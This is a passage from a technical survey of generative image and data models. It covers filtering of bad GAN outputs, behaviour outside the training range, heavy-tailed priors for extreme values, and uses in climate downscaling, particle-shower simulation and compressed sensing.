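The estimate works because a small step $\varepsilon$ changes the output by about $J\varepsilon$, whose squared length averages $\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2$. With ten steps, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of about 4% if the output changes equally fast in 100 latent directions. This rises to 45% if one direction accounts for nearly all the change, as it might where the generator crosses from one mode to another. An estimate with a 45% error is good enough to recognize a very steep region but not to rank similar outputs reliably.

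On a toy dataset of nine Gaussians, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest scores gave almost perfect precision. Precision without the filter had leveled off at about 80%, so roughly a third of the discarded samples must have been good.

The table below shows the results on images, with precision and recall in percent. The last column follows from the precisions. On MNIST, for example, 8.8% of all outputs before filtering were bad, and 5.4% were bad but passed the stricter filter.

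| Data | Outputs kept | Precision | Recall | FID | Bad outputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 91.2 | 93.7 | 24.3 | – |
| MNIST | 90% | 92.5 | 92.9 | 26.9 | 23% |
| MNIST | 80% | 93.3 | 91.8 | 33.1 | 39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 86.3 | 88.2 | 259.7 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 88.6 | 86.6 | 257.4 | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 89.8 | 84.9 | 396.2 | 40% |
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 74.3 | 70.3 | 634.8 | – |
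| CIFAR10 | 90% | 76.0 | 69.4 | 631.3 | 16% |
| CIFAR10 | 80% | 76.9 | 68.6 | 725.0 | 28% |

Discarding a fifth of the outputs at random would remove about a fifth of the bad ones. The filter removed about twice as many bad outputs as that on the two simpler datasets, but only slightly more on CIFAR10. Most of the images it discarded were good; on MNIST, about 83% of them counted as realistic. These figures are approximate because nearest-neighbor precision also rejects some good images, but they fit the earlier evidence that many bad outputs on CIFAR10 have causes other than gaps between modes.

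Recall fell in every case, and FID rose sharply when the filter kept 80% of outputs. These FIDs use classifiers trained on each dataset, so they aren't comparable with FIDs reported elsewhere. FID is also unreliable when the data have separate modes, but since recall fell too, some of the increase probably reflects lost variety.

Tanielian and colleagues claim that the filter achieves higher precision than a Gaussian-mixture prior or several generators. On MNIST it effectively tied with several generators (93.3 against 93.4), but on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 it was more than two points ahead. The filter also works on an existing generator without retraining.

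### The truncation trick

The truncation trick of Brock and colleagues redraws any coordinate of $z$ whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. It changes nearly every latent vector, so it isn't a filter in the usual sense. BigGAN uses 120 latent numbers for its 128×128 images. An ordinary draw has about a 0.4% chance of needing no changes at a threshold of 2, and about a one in $10^{20}$ chance at a threshold of 1. At the lower threshold, the generator therefore receives vectors unlike any it was trained on, which helps explain why truncation didn't work well for many of their models.

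BigGAN's results at 256×256 pixels show how much the trick can reduce variety. The Inception Score is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes, but it doesn't penalize a lack of variety within a class.

| Setting | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 142 |
| Truncation with the lowest FID | 7.7 | 178 |
| Truncation that matches the Inception Score of real photographs | 9.3 | 233 |
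| Truncation with the highest Inception Score | 25 | 291 |

Mild truncation improved both scores. At the strongest setting, the classifier recognized the images more confidently than real photographs, but FID nearly tripled. A generator can therefore lose much of its variety and still produce images that are easier for a classifier to recognize than photographs.

StyleGAN has its own version, which moves each vector $w$ toward the average $\bar w$:

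$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

At $\psi=1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi=0$ every latent vector produces nearly the same image. Precision rises and recall falls as $\psi$ shrinks. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same overall trend for precision.

How well truncation works also depends on the class. Tanielian and colleagues compared it with their Jacobian filter on a BigGAN already suited to truncation. The filter could do better on bubbles and house finches, which vary a lot from picture to picture, while truncation worked particularly well on parachutes. Brock and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on JFT-300M, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs than ImageNet. The Inception Score usually peaked at moderate truncation on JFT-300M, but tended to peak near the strongest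 setting on ImageNet.

One possible reason is that a varied class has several modes of its own, so pulling inputs toward the origin may produce more images between those modes.

The Jacobian filter gives higher scores to diverse classes, such as football helmets, than to uniform ones, so a single threshold for all classes would remove more images from the diverse classes, including many good ones. Ranking outputs within each class, as Tanielian and colleagues did for BigGAN, avoids this problem.

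### Letting the discriminator decide

The discriminator has spent the whole of training learning to recognize its generator's outputs. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used it to correct the distribution of the outputs. Rearranging the formula for the ideal discriminator $D^*$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}=\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=e^{\ell(x)},$$

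where $\ell(x)$ is the number that the discriminator computes just before converting it to a probability. If $M$ is the largest value of this ratio, the rule is to accept each output with probability

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{M\,p_g(x)}=e^{\ell(x)-\log M}.$$

Suppose the data have two equally common modes, A and B, and the generator sends 60% of its outputs to A, 30% to B and 10% to the gap between them. The largest ratio of data probability to generator probability is at B, where $M=0.5/0.3\approx1.67$.

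| Region | Share of data | Share of outputs | Ratio | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |
| Mode B | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 100% | 50% |
| Gap | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The filter removes every output in the gap and restores the balance between the modes. It accepts 60% of the outputs overall. A simpler rule that kept only outputs with a ratio above 1 would eliminate mode A, even though every image in it was good.

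With a perfect discriminator and a generator that covers all the data, the accepted outputs follow the data distribution exactly. A real discriminator breaks this guarantee because the rule relies on its exact scores. If $\ell$ is too low by 2 throughout mode A, that mode's acceptance rate falls by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, and its share of the accepted outputs drops from 50% to 12%. If the discriminator gives the gap the same score as mode A, outputs from the gap still make up 8% of the accepted ones. Even with a perfect discriminator, this method cannot restore a mode that the generator never produces.

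Azadi and colleagues acknowledge that the real and generated distributions clearly don't have the same support on large datasets, so the true ratio could be zero for most outputs. They also acknowledge that a discriminator trained to perfection on a finite dataset would accept only the training images. They hope that an imperfect discriminator will still rank better outputs above worse ones, even where the true ratio would be zero for both. This hope is reasonable, but the guarantee no longer holds, so users have to test whether the ranking works.

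The rule can also reject almost everything. In a test on 20,000 outputs, 98.9% had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of acceptance. The researchers therefore added an adjustable constant $\gamma$. If $r$ is the acceptance probability under the original rule, the new one is approximately

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)e^{\gamma}}.$$

For photographs, $\gamma$ was set so that an output at the 80th percentile had an even chance of being accepted. Outputs far above that level are almost always accepted, so the rule no longer corrects their relative proportions.

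### How the discriminator filter performed

On a grid of 25 Gaussians, the filter raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%. The samples covered an average of 24.8 modes both before and after filtering. But a mode counted as covered if it contained even one good sample out of 10,000, so a mode that had become very rare would still count.

Accepting outputs at random instead of using a fixed cutoff helps the filter preserve variety. Azadi and colleagues compared it with a cutoff set to accept the same share of samples. Without extra training of the discriminator, the cutoff had the highest precision (share of good samples) of any method but reached only four of the 25 modes. Choosing a filter by precision alone would therefore have meant choosing the one with the least variety. With extra training, the cutoff still missed five modes.

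On ImageNet, they tested the filter on SAGAN, a conditional GAN that was then among the best, and on an improved version. The filter raised the improved version's Inception Score from 62.4 to 76.1 and lowered its FID from 14.79 to 13.57. The lower FID suggests that the filter didn't severely reduce variety. Stricter settings accepted as few as 14% of outputs, or about one in seven. After a certain point, rejecting more images didn't help. Some images that a classifier couldn't recognize still received high acceptance probabilities, which the researchers attribute to the imperfect discriminator.

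The discriminator may need extra work before anyone can use it this way. SAGAN's training objective doesn't produce probabilities, so Azadi and colleagues added a final layer and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A discriminator that has memorized its training photographs, as BigGAN's had, might favor outputs merely because they resemble those photographs. Testing the filter on held-out real images would help reveal this, because a reliable filter should accept most of them.

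*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a variant based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs the same ratio but works better on high-dimensional data. The variant compares each new output with the last accepted one, so it doesn't require $M$. With either method, the user discards many outputs and can keep only images the generator already makes. The paper instead uses the discriminator's gradient to modify the outputs. This wastes fewer samples, but because it modifies outputs to increase the discriminator's score, a user should check the results with something other than that discriminator.

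### Distance to real images

A per-image realism score adapts the balls that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew around real images to measure precision. For each real image $x_i$, take the radius $r_i$ of its ball and divide it by the distance to the generated image $y$ in feature space. The score is the largest result:

$$R(y)=\max_i \frac{r_i}{\lVert y-x_i\rVert}.$$

A score of at least 1 means that the image lies inside at least one ball. The score uses only balls with a radius below the median, to prevent outliers from dominating.

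The earlier example with real points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the effect. With $k=2$, the radii are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 8. If all the balls count, the generated points 1.5 and 6 both score 2, although 6 is far from any real point. With only the small balls, 1.5 still scores 2 but 6 scores 0.25. But a generated point at 10.1, almost identical to a real one, also scores low, at 0.12. A filter based on this score would reject good images of unusual things, making the generator's outputs less varied.

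The score also requires generating each image and running a feature network, which *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) describes as too slow for large numbers of images. The paper proposes a "latent density score" that needs only the latent vector, and reports that outputs with low density scores also tend to have low realism scores. Discarding low-scoring vectors before generating their images could save time. The latent density score is a weaker check on the remaining images, because an ordinary-looking latent vector can still produce a bad image.

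### Units that produce artifacts

Some faults come from particular units inside the generator. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier method in which people look at the images that activate each unit most strongly and label the unit as normal or defective. Switching off the defective units repairs the images. The method can also find defective units without human labels.

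It also describes a method in which people label whole images as normal or defective, and a linear classifier trained on those labels divides the latent space into two regions. The classifier can flag a latent vector before the generator runs. But its boundary is flat, and the latent vectors that produce defective images may lie in many small regions on both sides of it.

To filter outputs, the owner would record how active the defective units are for each image and set aside those with high values. This adds almost no computation, since the generator already computes these values. It should work best for recurring local faults, such as a smear that always comes from the same unit. It seems less suited to an image made of normal parts in an impossible arrangement.

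### Would these filters catch an output found by search?

Tanielian et al., Azadi et al., and Brock et al. tested their methods on random samples, not on outputs found by searching for a foreign target. Their results therefore give no detection rate for such outputs.

The Jacobian filter can miss outputs that are far from the data. In the one-dimensional example from the beginning, the generator outputs 7 at $z=500$, although the data lie at −2 and +2. Its slope there is 0.01, the same as for nearly all ordinary samples, so the filter would keep the 7 while rejecting outputs in the gap between −2 and +2. A real generator may behave differently, but it need not be steep wherever its output is out-of-distribution.

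The discriminator is also unreliable for flagging individual outputs, because an output found by search may resemble neither the real nor the generated examples the discriminator was trained on. If a generator of house numbers produces a shoe, the discriminator might reject it or might give it an arbitrary score.

Distance to real images looks more promising because it doesn't depend on how the image was produced. Friedman and Weiss's nearest-neighbor baseline always beat chance when it used a trained network's features. But their outliers were easy to detect, and filtering by distance would still reject some good images.

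To test the filters fairly, researchers should set each filter's threshold so that it rejects, say, 1% of ordinary outputs, and then count how many of the outputs found by search it catches. They should then repeat the search with the filter's score as an extra penalty, because anyone with a copy of the filter could do the same. Pasquini and colleagues added a penalty in this way to get their latent vectors past a statistical test.

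### Generators trained to produce outliers

Another way to build a filter is to train a detector on examples of what it should reject. Real examples can be rare or expensive, so researchers have trained generators to produce them. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Some early methods used GANs to make samples in low-density regions near the edge of the data. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) later fitted a Gaussian to each class in a classifier's feature space and drew unlikely points from it instead of generating images.

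*Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* first trains a GAN that can estimate the probability density of an image. It then trains a second generator with a loss that penalizes both high density and distance from the normal data, which pushes the outputs toward the edge of the distribution. Two more loss terms keep the outputs varied. However, density can be misleading for photographs, because smooth images from outside the training data have received high likelihoods.

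Amigo and Bui's *Cascade Watchdog* used such examples to improve an existing detector for handwritten digits. The first detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and it flags images that it rebuilds badly. Amigo and Bui trained a generator to distort digits until they were close to the limit of what the autoencoder would accept. They then trained a classifier as a second detector to separate the distorted digits from normal ones.

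The autoencoder missed 653 pictures of clothing. The second classifier caught about 40% of them without rejecting any normal digits, and 77% when it rejected 3% of normal digits. This is a useful gain, but all the test outliers came from Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing is quite easy to tell from digits. The pictures that both detectors missed had strokes and ovals like those of digits.

More recent methods use diffusion models. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, start from a text prompt for a known class and steer the image away from that class as the model removes noise. One version uses an ordinary classifier's outputs $f_k(x)$ for the $C$ classes to compute an energy,

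$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is high when the classifier finds little evidence for any class. At each step, the software estimates the finished image and moves it in the direction that raises the energy. The other version raises the distance to the nearest training images in the classifier's feature space.

The size of the steps determines how strange the images become. A detector can't learn to separate images that are too close to the training data, and it learns to reject only obvious cases when the images are too far away. Gao and colleagues therefore combined images from 25 settings. They report that training on these images improved detection more than earlier methods did.

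The final detector combines energy with feature distance, and weights the two by comparing the whole test set with held-out normal images. An image's score can therefore depend on the other images in the test set, which makes the detector awkward to use in a service that checks images one at a time. The detector also learns from outliers that a particular classifier rates as unusual, so its owner should test it on the faults of the generator it is meant to check.

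## Asking a conditional generator for conditions outside its training range

Users of conditional generators rely on each output matching its condition, but they often request conditions that the training data lack. These may be a value between two training values, a new combination of familiar attributes, or a value above the training maximum. Generators often handle in-between values well. They produce new combinations only after training on enough different ones, and they are least reliable above the maximum.

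### Why a realistic output is not evidence

In a conditional GAN, both networks receive the condition $c$, and the objective averages over the conditions in the training set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}(x\mid c)}[\log D(x,c)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z,c),c))]\Big].$$

A condition that never occurs in training has no weight in this average. In the earlier example, the training conditions ran from 10 to 100 and a user asked for 200. If each output should be about as large as its condition, two generators could fit the training data equally well:

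$$G_1(z,c)=c\,(1+0.1z),\qquad G_2(z,c)=\min(c,100)\,(1+0.1z).$$

The generators $G_1$ and $G_2$ give the same outputs for every training condition, so they have the same loss. But when the condition is 200, which is outside the training range, $G_1$ returns values near 200 and $G_2$ returns ordinary-looking values near 100.

We can't use the discriminator to tell which generator is right at 200, because it wasn't trained on real and generated examples for that condition. Fixing the condition also doesn't keep the output in distribution, since the earlier latent searches found out-of-distribution images under every class label.

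### Values between the training values

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the simpler case of unconditional models, which take no condition as input. They trained GANs and VAEs on synthetic pictures, chose exactly which attributes the training set contained, and measured the attributes of the outputs.

Even a GAN trained only on pictures with six colored dots produced pictures with anywhere from four to nine. The training sets in these experiments had 100,000 to a million pictures, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the errors.

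*Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) describes a way to prevent this. A GAN trained with pictures of four, five and seven dots as negative examples drew only pictures with six dots. The method works when the developer knows in advance which mistakes to rule out.

Zhao and colleagues trained GANs on disks with two different proportions of red, and the outputs depended on how far apart the two proportions were. When the training disks were 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, a proportion that never appeared in training. When they were 30% or 90% red, the outputs formed two separate groups, each about as spread out as if the GAN had trained on that group's proportion alone.

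Blurring can explain part of the peak at 35%. If each training value spreads into a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least five percentage points, the two curves add up to a single peak in the middle. But the GAN's outputs were more concentrated around 35% than this sum predicts, so the GAN did more than blur the values separately. The experiment suggests that generators fill small gaps between training values more readily than large ones. It doesn't show how accurately a generator would produce 35% when given that value as a condition, because these GANs received no condition.

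### New combinations of familiar attributes

A generator's training set may contain red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres but no yellow cubes. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a generator would produce such missing combinations. In one test, the disks in the pictures had five sizes, nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, and five proportions of red, making 2,025 combinations. The researchers put between 10 and 400 of these in the training set. In a second test, each picture showed three handwritten digits, and the training set contained 10 to 160 of the 1,000 possible three-digit numbers.

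The GANs reproduced nearly every combination in the training set. They generated almost no new combinations when trained on only 10 or 20, but a significant number when trained on about 100. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of training pictures made no difference.

Zhao and colleagues' counting method may exaggerate this trend. They counted a new combination if it appeared at least a tenth as often as each training combination would if all were equally common. With 10 training combinations, a new one had to make up at least 1% of the outputs, but with 400 it needed only 0.025%. A GAN could produce the same few new combinations equally often in both cases, and they would count only in the second.

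Another experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't depend on that threshold. It used computer-drawn training scenes with two objects, in which one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the possible colorings. With 16 combinations of shapes and colors, the GAN only occasionally gave that pair a new coloring, but with 81 it used all the colorings almost evenly. The pair appeared about as often as in the training set.

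Whether generating a missing combination is a success depends on why it was missing. If a training set happens to contain no yellow cubes, a user will probably want the generator to make them. If it contains no black swans because the swans in that region are white, black swans in the output are errors. The training pictures alone don't distinguish the two cases.

### How far a generator can be steered

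BigGAN accepts a class label but no request for an object's size, position or color. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found directions in its latent space that act as such requests. They edited generated images, for example by enlarging them, and looked for a direction $w$ that reproduced the edit:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha w),\,\text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\big].$$

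Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two images. The loss ignored areas that the edit left blank, so the generator had to fill them in. When the researchers moved a daisy down, BigGAN added sky above it.

Beyond a certain strength, the images either stopped changing or became unrealistic. A Persian cat grew to a certain size and then stopped growing. Shifting moved the most common position of an object's center only between about 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and also rose beyond an eightfold zoom in or out.

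The failure is harder to notice when the cat stops growing. The picture still looks good, so FID may not reveal that it no longer matches the request.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs set these limits. A direction that turned red sports cars blue couldn't recolor fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the photographs. To test this more broadly, they generated 200 images at each end of each direction for each of 100 classes. They measured how far the average brightness, position or size moved and compared this with the attribute's standard deviation in the training photographs. Zooming changed the size of laptops, which varies a lot in the photographs, more than the size of robins, which varies little.

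The table below gives the correlations across classes. On the curved path, a small network chose each step from the current latent vector.

| Path through the latent space | Brightness | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All of these relationships were statistically significant, but squaring the correlations shows that the spread of the training data accounts for only 8% to 36% of the variation between classes. Errors by the object detector that measured size and position, and differences in how well BigGAN learned each class, may account for some of the rest.

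A generator can sometimes go beyond the spread of its training data. StyleGAN could turn faces green, although no green faces occur naturally in its training data. This fits the earlier evidence that StyleGAN's late layers can change colors without changing structure.

A request may also fail more because of the controls than because of the generator. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes what a model can produce from what its users can get it to produce. In its user study, text-to-image models were consistently hard to steer.

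Adding edited copies of the training images extended the limits for a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits, and training the generator and the direction together extended them further. But on CIFAR10, none of the methods Jahanian and colleagues tried gave realistic results, and joint training did worst. Where augmentation works, it does so by bringing the desired values into the training range.

### Why a Gaussian prior limits extreme values

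Some users need a generator to produce rare, very large values, such as the heaviest rainfall in a century. If the generator has a Gaussian prior, its Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how often it can produce such values. The same constant also sets a minimum on the share of outputs that fall between modes.

Let $f(z)$ be one of the generator's output numbers, such as the rainfall at one place, and let $M$ be its median. At least half of all latent vectors, by probability, give $f(z)\le M$. A vector that gives more than $M+t$ must be at least $t/L$ away from all of them, because $f$ can't rise faster than $L$ per unit of distance. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding a set of probability one half by $t/L$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(t/L)$. Only the remainder can lie beyond $M+t$:

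$$P\big(f(z)>M+t\big)\;\le\;1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t}{L}\right)\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-t^2/2L^2}.$$

*On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol and Miot, 2021) gives this proof for any number of latent dimensions. Its separate theorem about distance from the mean has $-2t^2/L^2$ in the exponent, which must be a misprint. For $f(z)=z$ and $L=1$, about 4.6% of draws are more than 2 from the mean, but the printed formula allows at most 0.07%.

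Many quantities in finance, geology and epidemiology have much heavier tails. Under a power law with exponent 2, for example, doubling a large value makes it four times as rare. The table below compares this with the generator's limit. Both start from the level that 1% of values exceed, and all values are distances above the median.

| Multiple of the 1% level | Power law with exponent 2 | Upper limit for the generator |
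|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.00016% |
| 3 | 0.11% | $1.5\times10^{-12}$ |
| 5 | 0.04% | $1.4\times10^{-31}$ |
| 10 | 0.01% | $5\times10^{-120}$ |

If these were daily values, values drawn from the power law would exceed twice the 1% level about once every 400 days, and the generator's outputs would exceed it at most once in about 1,700 years.

A steeper generator has the same problem at higher levels. One about six times as steep could match the power law at ten times the 1% level. At twenty times the 1% level, the highest probability it could give would be about $5\times10^{-14}$, while the power law gives one in 40,000. A generator can therefore fit the training data closely and still badly underestimate the probability of larger events.

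A common workaround is to train on logarithms and exponentiate the output. Suppose the median is 1 and 1% of values exceed 10. The logarithm of 100 is twice that of 10, so the limit on the share of values above 100 is now 0.00016%, as in the table's second row. This is much closer to the power law's 0.01% but still about 60 times too low, and the shortfall grows for larger values.

### Replacing the Gaussian prior

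Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, solved the problem by giving the generator heavy-tailed input. They draw a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$Z=\frac{U^{-\xi}-1}{\xi},$$

which follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The tail index $\xi$ controls how heavy the tail is, and a power law with exponent 2 has $\xi=1/2$. For that index, 1% of inputs exceed 18 and 0.01% exceed 198. The corresponding values for a Gaussian are only 2.3 and 3.7.

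Common networks built from linear layers and ReLU units are piecewise linear, so they only scale and shift inputs that are far enough from zero. Huster and colleagues prove that such a generator's output therefore either is bounded or has the same tail index as its input. Raising the absolute value of each output to a suitable power gives different outputs different tail indexes.

The training loss needs to change too. Many GAN losses depend on average distances, and for $\xi\ge1$ these averages can be infinite, which makes the gradients unstable. Huster and colleagues replace the distance $\lVert x-y\rVert$ with $\lVert x-y\rVert^{1/\gamma}$ and choose $\gamma$ larger than $\xi$, which keeps the average finite.

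They tested the method on four real datasets. The training and validation sets each contained less than 10% of the data, so the test set included more extreme events than the GANs had seen. The table below shows the error in the tail for two of the datasets, measured as the area between the real and generated tails on a logarithmic plot, so lower values are better.

| Input to the generator | Time between keystrokes | Wikipedia page views |
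|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.8 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian, with exponentiated output | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| Generalized Pareto | 21.1 | 4.5 |

The Pareto GAN also had the lowest tail error on the other two datasets, the number of links in a social network and daily changes in share prices. The generator with uniform input can't produce anything beyond a fixed bound, yet on both datasets it did at least as well as any other on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which mostly reflects common values. A good fit to common values is therefore no evidence that a generator handles extremes.

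In an artificial test with 1,000 output numbers, the average tail error was 132 for Gaussian input and 28 for the Pareto GAN. With Pareto input but the ordinary loss, it was 197, so changing the input alone did not reduce the error. Oriol and Miot warn that GANs with heavy-tailed priors are hard to train and numerically unstable.

The remedy also relies on an assumption about events nobody has observed. Huster and colleagues estimate $\xi$ from the training data, where extremes are scarce. If the true exponent is 3 and the estimate is 2, the generator will produce events beyond ten times the 1% level ten times too often.

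Later work has extended these ideas to other generators. *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) uses the same kind of Pareto input with a different training loss. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that standard normalizing flows have the same limitation as GANs. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) keeps the light-tailed input and removes the Lipschitz limit on the transformation. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) lists several recent methods that replace the Gaussian noise in diffusion and flow models with heavier-tailed noise.

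### Rainfall in future climates

Global climate models typically divide the Earth into cells 100 to 150 km wide, which is too coarse to project local rainfall. Regional models add detail by simulating the physics on a finer grid, but they take a lot of computing power to run. Researchers therefore train generators to imitate them, a task known as downscaling. The generator takes the coarse weather pattern as its condition and outputs a detailed rainfall map.

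Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025), in *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, compared two GANs, two diffusion models and three flow-matching models for New Zealand. They trained all seven on a regional simulation of 1960 to 2096 driven by one global climate model, then tested them on 560 simulated years driven by four others. To measure the effect of climate change, they compared rainfall in 1986–2005 with rainfall in 2080–2099.

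Most of the models captured changes in average rainfall reasonably well but underestimated the increase in extremes. Only one GAN and one flow-matching model reproduced that increase reliably. Rampal and colleagues conclude that neither realistic-looking maps nor good scores on standard measures guarantee a correct response to climate change.

Both GANs were trained with a penalty for errors in the heaviest rainfall, but only one succeeded, so the penalty was not sufficient. Two of the three flow-matching models started from heavy-tailed noise, and at least one of them failed, so heavy-tailed noise was not sufficient either.

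The tail bound doesn't fully explain the underestimates. The networks work with the logarithm of rainfall, so the bound applies to that logarithm, and it limits only the random variation for a given weather pattern. Warmer, wetter air can still shift the whole distribution upward, and a generator may underestimate the increase because it has learned that shift badly.

The training data already ran to 2096, so this did not test the models on a climate warmer than any in training. They still underestimated future extremes. The GAN in *Generative AI-Downscaling of Large Ensembles Project Unprecedented Future Droughts* (2025), which refines the output of 20 global models, had similar training data. Its developers chose the driving model with the highest climate sensitivity of those available from the regional simulations, so that training would cover the widest range of future conditions. They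 also report that this type of GAN can extrapolate to warmer climates. Training only on the years before 2030 and testing on the end of the century would check that claim more directly.

### Particle showers at unseen energies

When a fast particle enters a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy, it sets off a cascade of other particles called a shower. Physicists simulate showers with Geant4, a program that is accurate but slow. A GAN can produce showers much faster, and Geant4 can provide the correct distribution for any energy missing from the GAN's training data.

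*CaloGAN* (2017) describes an early GAN for this task. It multiplies the latent vector by a number proportional to the requested energy. Its discriminator judges whether a shower is real and compares the shower's total energy with the request. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) reports the results of requesting showers from this GAN at 1, 25, 50, 100 and 150 GeV, of which only 150 GeV was outside the training range.

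For the four requested energies within the training range, the generator most often produced an energy close to the request. For 150 GeV, the distribution was broader and its peak shifted back toward the training range. Some broadening is normal at higher energies, but the shift is an error. The latent vectors for 150 GeV were also unfamiliar to the generator, since they were typically 1.5 times as long as those for 100 GeV.

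*Deep generative models for fast photon shower simulation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2022) tested interpolation and extrapolation with a GAN and a VAE for a real detector at CERN. Both models were trained on about 10,000 photon showers at each of nine energies, which doubled at each step from 1 to 262 GeV.

At 25 GeV, which lies between two training energies, both models did as well on total energy and several measures of the shower's shape as they did at the neighboring energies.

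At 524 GeV, twice the highest training energy, both models produced total energies close to the target, but they matched the correct distribution less well than at 262 GeV. Two measures of the shower's width, however, were about as accurate as at 262 GeV.

That is a modest success for the GAN, because even within its training range it reproduced how energy spreads along a shower's length only for the lowest-energy showers. The researchers judged the results by comparing plots, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the models lost.

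They point out that nobody can tell from a single shower whether a model works, because showers vary at random. Testing the model requires comparing many of its showers with many from Geant4 at the same energy. To improve results at high energies, they suggest adding training showers above the highest energy users are expected to need, where fewer examples would be enough. Geant4 can simulate those extra showers, but developers who train a generator only on measurements can't add examples for conditions that nobody has measured.

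## Using a generator to restore images or screen for anomalies

To restore a blurred or incomplete picture, software searches a trained generator's outputs for one that agrees with the available data. To screen for anomalies, it searches for the output closest to a new picture and flags the picture if even that output is a poor match. Both uses assume that the generator can produce every plausible image and no implausible ones.

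Restoration and anomaly screening both assume that a generator can reproduce images like those it was trained on and can't reproduce others. Friedman and Weiss found that modern generators failed to reproduce their own training images accurately and often came closer to out-of-distribution images, so neither part of this assumption is safe. In restoration, the generator may replace something real but unusual with something ordinary. In screening, it may flag healthy scans or miss diseased ones.

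### Matching the measurements

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, studied how to recover an image from fewer measurements than it has pixel values. Write the unknown image as $x^*$, a list of $n$ numbers, and the $m$ measurements as

$$y = Ax^* + \eta,$$

where $A$ is a known matrix and $\eta$ is noise. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, infinitely many images fit the measurements. Bora and colleagues look for one that the generator can produce, by minimizing

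$$\lVert AG(z)-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The restored image is $G(\hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is the latent vector the search finds.

They prove a guarantee for random Gaussian measurements. If the generator has $k$ latent numbers and $d$ layers of a common type, about $kd\log n$ measurements (up to a constant factor) are enough to ensure, with high probability, that

$$\lVert G(\hat z)-x^*\rVert \;\le\; 6\min_z\lVert G(z)-x^*\rVert+3\lVert\eta\rVert+2\varepsilon.$$

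Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search falls short of the best possible fit to the measurements. The first term is six times the distance from the true image to the generator's range.

The factor of 6 comes from two properties of random measurements. They keep at least 80% of the distance between any two generator outputs, and they at most double the length of any fixed vector. Let $\bar x$ be the output closest to $x^*$, and ignore noise and search errors. The measurements of $\bar x$ then differ from $y$ by at most $2\lVert\bar x-x^*\rVert$. The search finds an output that fits $y$ at least as well, so the measurements of the two outputs differ by at most $4\lVert\bar x-x^*\rVert$. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the outputs are at most $5\lVert\bar x-x^*\rVert$ apart. Adding the distance from $\bar x$ to $x^*$ puts the search result within $6\lVert\bar x-x^*\rVert$ of $x^*$.

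More measurements can't remove the first term. If a patient has anatomy the generator can't produce, the theorem allows a large error, and the restored image may still look clean because it comes from the generator.

This limit affected even ordinary images. Bora and colleagues compared their method with Lasso, a standard technique that looks for an image described by few nonzero numbers. On handwritten digits, a VAE with 20 latent numbers did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso did with 400, but it stopped improving after 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it after 500. On 64×64 faces, Lasso produced better reconstructions than a DCGAN when both had more than 5,000 of a possible 12,288 measurements. A generator therefore helps most when there are few measurements, but its mistakes are also hardest to detect then because there is little data to check them against.

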